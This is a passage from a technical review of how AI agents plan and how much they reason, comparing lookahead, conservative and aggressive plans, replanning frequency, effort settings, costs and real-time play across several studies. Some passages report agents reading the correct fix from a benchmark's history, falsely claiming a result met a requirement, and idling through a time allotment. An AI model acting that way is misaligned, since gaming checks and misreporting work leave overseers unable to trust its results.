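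Replanning uses few calls because one plan covers several actions. Reasoning before every action uses many tokens, mainly because the model processes its earlier thoughts again at each later call. The figures exclude any reasoning the model does on its own before answering, the amount of which depends on its reasoning effort.

### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

Some forms of reasoning may fail even when nothing is hidden. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that an agent that reasons step by step behaves *greedily*, taking whichever next action looks best at the moment. In symbols, it chooses

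a = argmaxₐ û(s, a),

where û(s, a) is a score for taking action a in state s, and this score need not reflect what happens later.

The first proof relies on a misleading score. Suppose the score favors the kitchen, but only the library leads to a reward. The greedy agent earns nothing, however large the reward is. *Beam search*, which keeps several partial routes with the highest scores so far, can fail in the same way. If it keeps eight routes and nine dead ends score higher than the route to the reward, it discards that route immediately. An agent that looks past the first move finds the reward.

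The proof is valid, but its main premise is that the score can ignore the future. If the score correctly included everything that would follow, choosing the highest score would be optimal. A thought such as "the study is probably beyond the library" is an attempt to take the future into account. Whether written reasoning does this well enough has to be tested empirically.

Looking ahead has limits too. Wang and colleagues show that an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps can, in the worst case, fall short of the best result by at least

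R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward for a single step and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In a 26-step task, an agent that looks two steps ahead can miss eight such rewards, because each one arrives just after the point where it stops looking. The coffee shop has the same problem. An agent that considers only the next two weeks sees no benefit in ordering coffee that takes three weeks to arrive.

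### Testing single-step choice against lookahead

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions by following links in a database of facts. Each agent started at one entry and had to reach the entry that answered the question. They supplied a part of the database that always contained a valid path, so a failure couldn't be due to missing information. They used the same model throughout and changed only how the agent chose links.

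The single-step agent took the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept eight partial paths. Lookahead simulated two steps for each link and added up the scores. FLARE simulated 16 futures of up to three steps before each decision and used a model to score each future as a whole. It used those scores to revise the value of the first step, then took only one step before searching again.

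The researchers also identified *traps*, first steps that score well immediately but make the answer much harder or impossible to reach. In the table, accuracy is the average over four models and two agent frameworks on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of questions that often need several links. The other two columns combine three sets of questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Trap chosen first | Recovered after first error |
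|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps even more often than the single-step agent, though it answered slightly more questions. Keeping more options evidently doesn't help much with a misleading first step if the agent ranks them all by the same shortsighted score. When the researchers forced every agent to take a correct first step, the differences in performance disappeared.

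These results are good evidence that lookahead helps, but weaker evidence that reasoning is greedy. The single-step agent was designed to be greedy, choosing links by their immediate scores. The models, versions of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, are old and had no special training in long reasoning. FLARE also used about 21,000 tokens per question, though the single-step agent gained almost nothing from a larger token budget.

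A second test, on ALFWorld, weakens the strong claim. ReAct solved 61.3% of the tasks, ReAct with FLARE solved 77.8%, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting solved 77.4%. Training can apparently give an agent much of the benefit of explicit search. All these environments were also deterministic, and FLARE needs a way to simulate an action's effects, which an agent in an unfamiliar house or market may not have.

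### Lookahead that models write but don't use

More direct evidence comes from models that reason freely. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a board game in which each player tries to place four pieces in a row. They collected 9,696 complete reasoning texts from 14 models and used GPT-5 to list every sequence of moves considered in each text.

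They then tried to predict the models' moves from these lists. One method scored each candidate move only by the position right after it. A second also used the replies and further moves the model had written out. The first method predicted better for every model they could analyze. When the two disagreed and one was right, the first was right 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

Prediction alone can't show what caused a move, so the researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and had three models choose again. Deleting the discussion of the chosen move, along with the final conclusion, changed the three models' choices 32%, 39% and 60% of the time. When the researchers restored only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in at most 4.5% of cases. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well reduced that rate by no more than about two percentage points.

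The models therefore seem to write out possible futures but make little use of them, much as agents in STOCKTAKE diagnosed problems but did not act well on them. The deletion test doesn't fully establish this, because a paragraph about an immediate move may already contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead, and that paragraph stayed in the text.

Models that considered more moves still won more often, and GPT-OSS-120B both searched more and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. The advantage came from considering more alternatives for the next move; looking further ahead had no measurable benefit. However, the average model looked less than two moves ahead, counting both players' moves, so there was little deep search to evaluate. Chen and colleagues also suggest that ignoring distant predictions may be sensible if those predictions are unreliable.

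### Conservative and aggressive plans

If predictions are unreliable, an agent has to decide how much of a plan to base on them. Huang and colleagues call a plan *conservative* if it relies only on facts the agent has been told or observed. An *aggressive* plan fills the gaps with guesses and continues to the goal.

In the five-room house, a conservative agent first plans a move to the library, then one to the landing. There it sees the door to the study and plans the last two actions together. It makes three calls and no failed moves. The aggressive agent in the replanning example makes two calls and one failed move.

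Either kind of agent can act as a *planner*, which writes the actions itself, or as a *formalizer*, which writes a PDDL description for a classical planner to solve. Huang and colleagues tested all four combinations with DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. In Coin Collector, the agent had to fetch a coin. It knew which of nine rooms held the coin, but not how the rooms connected. In a modified ALFWorld, it had to move an object to a given place in a five-room house without knowing how the rooms connected or where anything was. Each domain had 100 problems.

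Coin Collector uses numbered rooms, so agents can't use common sense to guess which rooms are neighbors. In one condition, the researchers therefore gave the aggressive agents a *prior*, which is information an agent has before observing anything. This prior consisted of ten statistics, for example that room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86% of the problems. ALFWorld agents received no statistics but could use common sense about where household objects belong.

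A failed attempt is a round of planning that ends when the environment rejects an action. The following table averages the results for the three models in Coin Collector.

| Method | Solved | Failed attempts | Calls | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative planner | 100% | 0.04 | 4.4 | 53 |
| Aggressive planner | 99% | 2.8 | 3.8 | 103 |
| Aggressive planner with priors | 100% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 87 |
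| Conservative formalizer | 92% | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1,665 |
| Aggressive formalizer | 91% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1,470 |
| Aggressive formalizer with priors | 90% | 2.1 | 3.3 | 1,245 |

With priors, aggressive planners used 42% fewer calls than conservative ones, and aggressive formalizers used 36% fewer. Without priors, aggressive planners saved only about half a call per problem and failed far more often. Huang and colleagues repeated the Coin Collector tests twice more with DeepSeek-Flash and found the same pattern.

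The similar success rates are less informative than they look because each agent had as many attempts as a logical agent could need in the worst case, so a competent agent would almost always finish. A simple program that walked to the nearest unvisited room also solved all 100 problems. The formalizers' lower average is due mainly to Qwen3.8-27B, which often wrote faulty PDDL and solved about three-quarters of the problems with either kind of plan.

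The 42% saving also combines the effects of aggressive planning and of the statistics, because conservative agents never received the statistics. About a third of the difference in calls remains when aggressive planners don't have them either, and the statistics account for the rest. A conservative agent could use the statistics just to decide which door to try first, but nobody tested such an agent.

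ALFWorld gave similar results for planners. DeepSeek-Flash solved 98% of the problems with aggressive plans, averaging 3.8 calls and 2.8 failed attempts, and 100% with conservative plans, averaging 5.7 calls and 1.3 failed attempts. Formalizers did much worse. Caution about hidden facts doesn't help much when the model can't describe the known facts correctly. With DeepSeek-Flash, the aggressive formalizer solved 75% of the problems and the conservative one 63%, each with more than ten failed attempts per problem.

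The same was true of DeepSeek-Flash's conservative formalizer in Coin Collector. About 96% of its failures there occurred because the PDDL file gave the wrong location for the agent, usually the starting room, which the agent had already left.

### Why calls and output tokens disagree

In Coin Collector, aggressive planners with priors made the fewest calls but wrote 64% more output tokens than conservative planners. An aggressive planner writes a whole route in each call, about 34 tokens on average, and after a failure it writes most of the route again. A conservative planner writes about 12 tokens per call, usually just the next move.

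Formalizers that make fewer calls also write fewer tokens, because each call produces a whole PDDL description, whether or not it contains guesses.

The more useful measure depends on the price and length of the input that each call rereads. In the five-room house, the conservative agent reads 1,650 tokens and writes 40, while the aggressive agent reads 1,110 and writes 60. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the conservative agent costs the equivalent of 1,850 input tokens and the aggressive agent 1,410, so the aggressive agent is cheaper even though it writes more.

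The published output-token counts also exclude hidden reasoning, which the three providers don't report consistently. A planner that writes a 12-token action may have generated hundreds of reasoning tokens first. The counts therefore can't show which method generated less text overall, and comparing the number of calls is safer.

### The risk of treating priors as facts

PDDL makes it hard to express uncertainty. In an ordinary PDDL file, a door either exists or doesn't, and the classical planner assumes that any connection not in the file doesn't exist. If an aggressive formalizer has information that a connection exists 86% of the time, it must either include the connection as a fact or omit it. Huang and colleagues found that formalizers often included high-probability connections.

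An agent can reasonably assume the most likely door when making a single move that it can undo. But the risk grows with the length of the plan. If a route needs three connections, each with an independent 85% chance of existing, the whole route has only a 61% chance of existing.

A more serious error is to keep a prior after observing that it is false. With priors, the Gemini-3-Flash formalizer's failures that contradicted known connections rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per problem. In some of these cases, it restored a likely connection that it had already found to be absent. A Bayes filter would have set the probability of that connection to zero.

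Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics they used as priors from the same 100 problems they used for testing, so the priors were as accurate as possible. Their warning about unreliable information is reasonable given how the models behaved, but the size of the danger is unknown because they did not test wrong or outdated priors.

### Starting with a guess and then becoming careful

Two hybrid strategies are meant to combine the advantages of both kinds of plan. In the *free* version, the model decides whether to guess or to plan only from what it knows. In the *fixed* version, it starts by guessing and, after a set number of failures, plans only from what it knows.

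With priors, the fixed planner averaged 1.05 failed attempts and 2.9 calls, which was 31% fewer failures and 13% more calls than the aggressive planner. The free planner behaved almost exactly like the aggressive one when it had priors. Without them, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B became more careful and had less than half as many failures as with purely aggressive planning. This suggests that these models adjust somewhat to how much they know.

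Hybrids worked less reliably for formalizers. With DeepSeek-Flash, the fixed hybrid failed more often than either pure strategy, mostly because it kept losing track of the agent's location.

The averages for planners with priors show when each strategy is worthwhile. Let one call cost c, and let a failed action cost f in addition to any calls needed to recover. The average costs are then:

- aggressive: 2.53c + 1.53f
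- fixed hybrid: 2.87c + 1.05f
- conservative: 4.37c + 0.04f

The aggressive planner is best if a failed action is less bad than about 0.7 extra calls, and the conservative planner is best if it is worse than about 1.5. The hybrid is best in between. Without priors, aggressive planning beats conservative planning only if a failure is less bad than about a fifth of an extra call. An agent clicking through a website might meet these conditions for aggressive planning, but an agent handling laboratory samples almost certainly wouldn't.

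Failures in Coin Collector are unusually mild because a rejected move leaves the agent where it was and shows it that something is wrong. Even there, in 20% of planning rounds, an aggressive agent went through a real door into a different room from the one it had planned to enter. Nearly all of those rounds ended in a rejected action later in the same plan. In a coffee shop, the supplier would accept an order based on a false guess about demand, so no rejection would warn the agent.

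## How often and how much to reason

A rejected action is an obvious cue to plan again, but many mistakes produce no such cue. An agent therefore needs another rule for when to reason, and its developer has to decide how much reasoning to allow.

### Frequency, length and steps

The amount an agent thinks during a task depends on three quantities: the number of steps it takes (n), the share of those steps at which it reasons (f), and the number of tokens it writes each time it reasons (ℓ). If an action takes a tokens, the agent writes about

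n × (a + fℓ)

tokens in all. The number of steps matters even more for the tokens it reads, because each call rereads the earlier text. If the task description has c tokens, each observation has o, and the reasoning stays in the context, the agent reads about

nc + (a + o + fℓ) × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens. The table uses the token sizes from the five-room house (c = 500, a = 10, o = 40 and ℓ = 150). It assumes that the agent reasons and acts in the same call, and that an output token costs as much as five input tokens.

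| Agent | Steps | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 20 | 19,500 | 200 | 20,500 |
| Reasons at every step | 20 | 48,000 | 3,200 | 64,000 |
| Reasons at every step and needs half as many | 10 | 14,000 | 1,600 | 22,000 |

Reasoning triples the cost if the agent still takes 20 steps, but adds only 7% if the agent takes 10. A provider's effort setting can change f, ℓ and n at once, so a test that varies only this setting can't show which of them caused the result.

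### When a new plan is worth its cost

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose a rule for choosing when to plan. Let V(h, p) be the reward an agent can expect if it has history h and follows plan p. The gain from planning is the average improvement over the current plan:

gain = E[V(h, new plan)] − V(h, current plan).

The agent should plan when this gain exceeds

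cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability.

The token cost is proportional to the length of the plan. The harm from delay depends on how much the agent loses while it thinks. An agent that keeps changing its plan may also go back and forth without finishing anything. Paglieri and colleagues write the harm from this instability as k × f × (1 − Q), where k is a constant, f is the planning frequency and Q is the average plan quality, so frequent planning does the most harm when the plans are poor.

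Suppose an agent running a shop plans to order 20 bags a week, and writing a new plan costs 50 cents. After an unexpected sellout, there may be a 10% chance that a new plan would save $200. The expected gain is $20, so replanning is worthwhile. After a week of normal sales, the chance may be only 0.1%, and the agent should keep its plan because the expected gain of 20 cents is less than the cost of replanning.

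The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because the agent has to estimate how good a new plan would be before writing it. The rule also seems to count instability twice, because V is already lower for a plan that makes the agent behave erratically. In practice, Paglieri and colleagues train agents on the reward they earn, with an optional penalty for planning tokens, and rely on training to find a good balance instead of calculating the gain or the instability term.

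### Planning every few steps

Paglieri and colleagues tested fixed planning frequencies in two partially observable environments. In the first, a graph search, the agent moves between numbered points to find a target and sees only the connections near its position. The second is Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and defends itself against creatures. Llama 3.3 70B played 100 games at each frequency. Some of the Crafter results follow.

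| Planning | Average reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps raised the reward by about 10% and used 21 times as many output tokens. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and lost most of that gain. In the graph search, the best frequency was also between never planning and planning at every step.

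Agents that planned at every step in the graph search also returned most often to the point they had just left, which fits the idea of instability. However, agents that never planned also backtracked often, so agents may backtrack just because they are lost. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that longer contexts may also have distracted the model. This seems less likely, because their software deleted the old plan whenever the agent wrote a new one and kept at most 16 observations.

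These results come from an old model without special training in long reasoning, so there is little reason to expect four steps to be the right interval for a current model. The best frequency differed even among the models tested. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its built-in reasoning turned off, did better in the graph search when it never planned or planned about once at the start.

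An agent that plans only when it needs to should do better than one that plans on a fixed schedule. But when Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models mostly planned always or never. The researchers got better results by training Llama 3.1 8B, first to imitate 1,024 Crafter games in which the larger model planned every two to 12 steps, and then with reinforcement learning. The trained agent scored 0.387 with 1,714 output tokens. This was slightly higher than the larger model's best score and took 85% fewer tokens. A version trained the same way without plans scored 0.298.

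The comparison with the larger model is somewhat unfair, because only the smaller one had been trained on Crafter. The imitation stage was essential. When Paglieri and colleagues skipped it, the agent that could plan scored lower (0.210) than the one that couldn't (0.274).

### What the effort setting does

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change its reasoning effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured how this setting affects eight models on four benchmarks. Two benchmarks consist of mathematics and science questions that a model answers in a single call. In the other two, agents carry out tasks in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench) or fix problems in existing software (SWE-Bench Pro). For each model and benchmark, only the effort changed.

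The following table shows the percentage of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks each model solved. "Top" is the highest setting tested, and a dash means there is no result for that setting.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66 | 76 | 76 | 85 | 82 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 61 | 65 | 69 | 74 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39 | 49 | 53 | 63 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 57 | 64 | 71 | 75 |
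| Kimi K3 | – | 78 | – | 81 | 73 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58 | – | – | 72 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65 | 56 | – | 64 | 70 |
| Inkling | 43 | 31 | 29 | 36 | 37 |

The three GPT-5.6 models generally did better with more reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5 solved as many tasks with no reasoning as at its top setting, and Inkling did best with no reasoning. But each agent attempted each task only once per setting, so most of these figures have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

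All eight models also failed some tasks at their highest effort setting that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to top effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

Chance alone could explain this, so it doesn't show that extra reasoning made any task harder. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task at either effort setting will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). If effort makes no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to five happens more than half the time.

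Sun and colleagues also examined DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks that five of the models had attempted four times at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four attempts at the higher setting failed, and still found losses between every pair of neighboring settings. Chance could produce losses even under this stricter rule. A task with a 30% chance of success per attempt at both settings has about an 18% chance of being solved at least once in four attempts at the lower setting and never in four at the higher one. Sun and colleagues say in a footnote that these reversals occur at rates comparable to chance.

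*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) similarly warns that even one run over 445 tasks can't reliably detect a difference of less than about five percentage points on a single model. The losses are weak evidence that a higher setting reduces success, but they matter to someone who runs an agent once, because a higher setting can fail on a task that a lower setting would have solved.

### Paying more for easy tasks

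The evidence on cost is stronger. Sun and colleagues looked at the tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where more effort could not have improved the result. Costs on these tasks were up to 42 times as high at the highest setting as at the lowest. A model that adjusted its reasoning to each task's difficulty would have kept costs low on them even at high effort.

On Terminal-Bench, going from low to top effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by three for Claude Sonnet 5. On easy SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of the increase came from longer runs, since the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 and the model had to reread the growing context on each call. Input tokens accounted for $0.43 of the extra $0.97.

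Turning reasoning off can also cost more. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much because the extra input tokens cost more than was saved on reasoning tokens. The effect is stronger than in the example at the start of this section, where reasoning at every step halved the number of steps and nearly offset its own cost.

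Higher effort can change what an agent does as well as how long it thinks. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the software project's history contains the correct fix for some problems. GPT-5.6-sol read this fix in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at top effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate fell from 77% to 59% at top effort and from 61% to 59% at low effort, so the apparent benefit of more effort disappeared.

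Other models still did better with more reasoning effort in the corrected version. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 55% at low effort to 73% at its top setting, and Inkling improved from 25% to 55%. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks, but the gains are too large to dismiss.

### Starting low and escalating

If more effort helps only on some tasks, users would want to know in advance which ones. Sun and colleagues had models choose their own effort after reading the task description, but overall this did no better than choosing at random.

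An alternative is to start at the lowest effort, check the result, and start again at the highest effort if the first attempt failed. Let the low-effort attempt cost L and succeed with probability p, and let the high-effort attempt cost H. The average cost is

L + (1 − p)H,

which is less than H if L is less than pH. For example, if the first attempt costs 40% as much as the second, it has to succeed more than 40% of the time. The real threshold is usually somewhat higher, because tasks that fail at low effort are likely to be expensive at high effort too.

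Sun and colleagues calculated the results of this strategy from their recorded runs. Compared with always using top effort on Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate by 5.6 percentage points and cut its cost by 17%. For Kimi K3, the success rate rose by 11 points and the cost fell by 31%. The strategy could not solve fewer tasks for any model or benchmark, because it keeps every low-effort success and adds the recorded high-effort successes. However, it did not always save money. On Terminal-Bench, it lowered the cost for four models and raised it for four others, including an 88% increase for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

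Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs for a fairer test that gives every strategy a second attempt. The table below shows the success rate and average cost per task when the agent retries only after a failure.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 60%, $1.69 | 77%, $3.80 | 80%, $6.04 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 35%, $0.61 | 65%, $1.69 | 72%, $2.38 |
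| GPT-5.6-luna | 3%, $0.03 | 57%, $0.31 | 71%, $0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44%, $3.81 | 59%, $10.99 | 64%, $17.61 |

For GPT-5.6-sol, escalating instead of retrying at low effort costs about $12 for each additional task solved. Using top effort from the start costs about $73 for each further success, so escalation is a good compromise unless those last few successes are valuable. For GPT-5.6-luna, low effort hardly ever works and starting at top effort costs only about 87 cents per further success, so starting low makes little sense. Comparing these strategies for an agent that can keep trying until it succeeds requires a separate calculation.

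Escalation needs a reliable way to detect failure and a way to start again. Software tests often provide both. The agent's own check isn't enough. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6-sol reported at top effort that its result met a numerical requirement, but the result failed the external test. In the coffee shop, the result of an order is unknown for weeks, and by then it is too late for the agent to place a better one. Delayed effects therefore remove much of the benefit of trying the low-effort option first.

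### Does more effort help in general?

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Accuracy rose in 15 and stayed the same or fell in the other 21. The abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. The models all date from 2025, and the "high" setting for the Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The result is good evidence that a modest amount of extra reasoning didn't reliably help those models, but we can infer little from it about current models at much higher settings.

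*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 600 office-computer tasks in which other agents give false or outdated reports. This is a form of partial observability, since the agent has to check the reports against other evidence. Models that used a larger share of their tokens for reasoning tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.70). Reasoning made up 9% of tokens for Claude Opus 5, one of the best models, and 91% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the worst.

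This correlation may arise because weak models reason at length when they are stuck, so it doesn't show that a given model would improve by reasoning less. Comparing low and high effort within each model is more informative. Seven of ten models passed more tasks at high effort, one passed the same number, and one had a pass rate 0.2 percentage points lower. Most gains were small, though Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 13.8% to 20.8%. The tenth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It got into loops and reached the limit of 20 steps in 89% of tasks.

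The step limit could matter more than reasoning effort. When Lai and colleagues raised the limit from 20 to 40 steps, the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 12.8% to 29.2%, a larger gain than any model got from extra effort.

Extra reasoning can help a great deal on some tasks. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), agents ran scientific experiments and estimated unknown quantities. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply as they reasoned more, but the improvement was expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't improve in the same way, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still scored poorly. Whether extra reasoning helps seems to depend on the combination of model and task, so developers have to test the one they plan to use.

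### How much of the reasoning is waste?

A hard task may need a lot of work, so an expensive run isn't necessarily wasteful. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) define waste as text or tool calls that one could remove without losing useful work. They used a language model to label four kinds of waste: repeating what is already in the context, fetching the same information twice, padding, and exploring options that turn out not to help. About 18% of output tokens were waste by this definition.

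Most of that waste came from exploration, which is easy to criticize only in hindsight. An agent that opens the wrong door has learned something if it didn't know where the door led. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat these detours separately from the other three kinds of waste, which an agent could have avoided with what it already knew.

To check whether the text marked as repetition and padding was unnecessary, researchers deleted it from Kimi K3's reasoning while the model worked. After each deletion, the model chose its next action again from the remaining reasoning.

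| Text deleted | Software tasks solved | Tool-use tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All reasoning | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The method in the second row removes 41% of the reasoning in the software tasks and 46% in the tool-use tasks, with little effect on success. This suggests that the model didn't need to read the deleted text when it chose an action. The model may still have needed to write that text, because restating a problem may have helped it produce the useful sentences that followed. The model also still spends time and tokens generating the text, since the software deletes it only afterward.

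The marking isn't always right, either. In a related test on the tool-use tasks, Zeng and colleagues deleted marked text after the first turn and let the agent continue. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved, and none went the other way.

They also found that raising Kimi K3's reasoning effort from none to low slightly improved success and saved 1.48 million tokens overall, mostly through shorter responses and fewer tool calls. This supports the finding by Sun and colleagues that turning reasoning off can increase total token use. Going from low to high effort used 0.99 million more tokens and raised success from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to maximum effort used another 0.80 million without measurably improving success.

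At this last stage, 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change, although the judge considered about two-thirds of the reasoning at maximum effort useful. Useful reasoning can still be unnecessary if the agent would have found another solution with less effort. Removing repetition would therefore eliminate only some of the excess tokens. Zeng and colleagues also found that Kimi K3 wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another at the same setting, so the name of a setting is a poor guide to how much an agent will reason.

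### Waiting for an answer

Two agents that generate the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time, because models generate text at different speeds and an agent may spend much of its time waiting for a program to finish. *Timely Machine* (2026) expresses the total time as the sum, over all steps, of the time spent generating text and the time spent running tools.

Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of a person's waiting time by dividing output tokens by the model's speed and valuing the resulting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. For GPT-5.6-sol at top effort on the easy SWE-Bench Pro tasks, including this cost raised the average from $1.24 to $4.62, which implies a wait of about six minutes. The estimate is too high if the person does something else while waiting, and too low if the agent's tools are slow.

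Users have to wait while the model thinks, but in these tests the delay doesn't make the agent's decisions worse. The graph search and Crafter also pause during that time, so the delay term in the rule that Paglieri and colleagues propose is practically zero. Even with almost no penalty for delay, planning at every step wasn't worthwhile.

### Thinking while the world moves

In an environment that doesn't pause, the state changes while an agent reasons about what it observed. Reasoning therefore delays the effect of an action, even where the environment itself adds no delay. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes this problem for simulated robots in fires, floods and strong winds. In the Mario game used in *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the character keeps moving under the last command while the model considers whether to jump, and may run into an enemy before the model answers.

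Suppose an agent picks the right action 60% of the time after two seconds of thought and 90% of the time after ten. The environment changes at random, on average once every m seconds, and any change while the agent is thinking makes its chosen action useless. The chance of a useful action after t seconds of thought is the chance of choosing correctly multiplied by e^(−t/m).

| Average time between changes | Two seconds of thought | Ten seconds of thought |
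|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 49% | 33% |
| 30 seconds | 56% | 64% |
| Environment pauses | 60% | 90% |

The two agents perform equally well when changes occur about every 20 seconds. A test that pauses the environment would favor the slower agent in all of these cases, including those where it would do worse in practice.

*LOLPlay* (2026) measured the effect of reasoning effort in a live environment, the video game League of Legends. On 36 tasks, low effort gave the best or tied-for-best success rate for every model tested. When GPT-6 Astra went from low to high effort, its response time more than doubled and its success rate fell by a third. The model reached 37.7% of intermediate goals at low effort, 40.3% at medium and 33.7% at high.

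The result fits the idea that slow answers do harm, but doesn't prove it. Higher effort changes the agent's decisions as well as its speed, and with 36 tasks a fall of a third may amount to only a few failures. The effort setting also doesn't control response time precisely. Another model, Sol, took 8.9 seconds per response at low effort, 11.4 at medium and 10.3 at high. A better experiment would run the same decisions with different artificial delays.

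*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) lets researchers vary a game's difficulty and time pressure separately. Its clock counts tokens instead of seconds, so the results don't depend on the speed of the computer. An agent that ran quick and slow reasoning in parallel did better than agents that used only one, and its advantage grew as the games became harder and the time shorter. The experiments used only DeepSeek models.

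Other designs try to keep slow reasoning from delaying action. The agent in *Reflex First, Reflect Later* acts at once and corrects its move when the slower reasoning is ready. *The World Won't Wait* moves the slow reasoning to the time between attempts, which works only if the agent gets another attempt. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) trains agents under a running clock, on the grounds that practice in a paused environment can't teach them when to stop thinking.

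### Do agents know how much time they have?

To decide whether more reasoning is worthwhile, an agent needs to estimate how much time or money the rest of the task will take. *BAGEN* (2026) tested this ability by recording complete runs and then returning the agent to each point in them, where it either estimated how much more it would need or declared the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the agents underestimated what remained more often than they overestimated it, and weaker models were more optimistic.

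This bias makes it hard to stop at the right time. An agent that always predicts it is nearly finished will keep working on a task it cannot complete. If it has a fixed budget, it may also use too much of it early and have too little left for the final steps.

*AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents in earlier tests kept making mistakes about time even when they had timestamps. An agent has to know the time and also relate it to the work that remains. It can follow an instruction about time without using the time well. For example, an agent told to work for two hours can work for half an hour and then sleep until the time is up. *AgentTime* records this outcome separately.

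## Success rate, time-to-success and tokens-to-success

Comparing agents means combining how often they succeed with the time and tokens they use, and the right way to combine these depends on what happens after a failure. If an agent can try again, a quick one that fails half the time may produce a result sooner than a careful one that seldom fails. But if a failure destroys a customer's data, speed is a poor reason to choose the quick agent.

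### The expected cost of one success

Suppose a user runs an agent on a task and starts again after each failure until a trial succeeds. Let r be the chance that a trial succeeds, x_s the average amount of time, tokens or money a successful trial uses, and x_f the average amount a failed one uses.

The user always needs a first trial. With probability 1 − r it fails, and the user is back at the start. The expected number of trials, N, is therefore

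N = 1 + (1 − r)N, which gives N = 1/r.

The last of these trials succeeds and the others fail, so the user can expect 1/r − 1 failures. The expected cost is

cost-to-success = x_s + (1/r − 1) x_f.

Jia and colleagues use this formula to calculate time-to-success and tokens-to-success. The average time or number of tokens per trial, counting both successes and failures, is r x_s + (1 − r) x_f, and dividing this by the success rate r gives the same formula. A reader therefore needs only the average per trial and the success rate to calculate either measure or to check reported figures for errors. The times that Jia and colleagues report for the monkey puzzles agree with this calculation, but many of their token figures don't.

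The table compares two imaginary agents.

| | Careful agent | Quick agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 50% |
| Seconds per trial | 100 | 40 |
| Tokens per trial | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Time-to-success | 111 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Tokens-to-success | 33,000 | 40,000 |

The careful agent succeeds more often and needs fewer tokens per success, but the quick agent needs less time per success. Extra reasoning reduces the time or tokens needed per success only if it raises the success rate by a larger factor than it raises the time or tokens used per trial. The careful agent's success rate is 1.8 times the quick agent's, but its trials take 2.5 times as long and use 1.5 times as many tokens. In the hard monkey puzzle, the notes and revisable plan slightly increased the tokens needed per success, because they doubled the tokens per trial but raised the success rate by a factor of only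 1.8.

Real agents can also rank differently by time than by tokens. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of 1,000 cases about understanding scenes and controlling robots. In one simulated task, Gemini 4 Argon reached a chair in 437 seconds and used 158,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 406 seconds but used 938,000 tokens.

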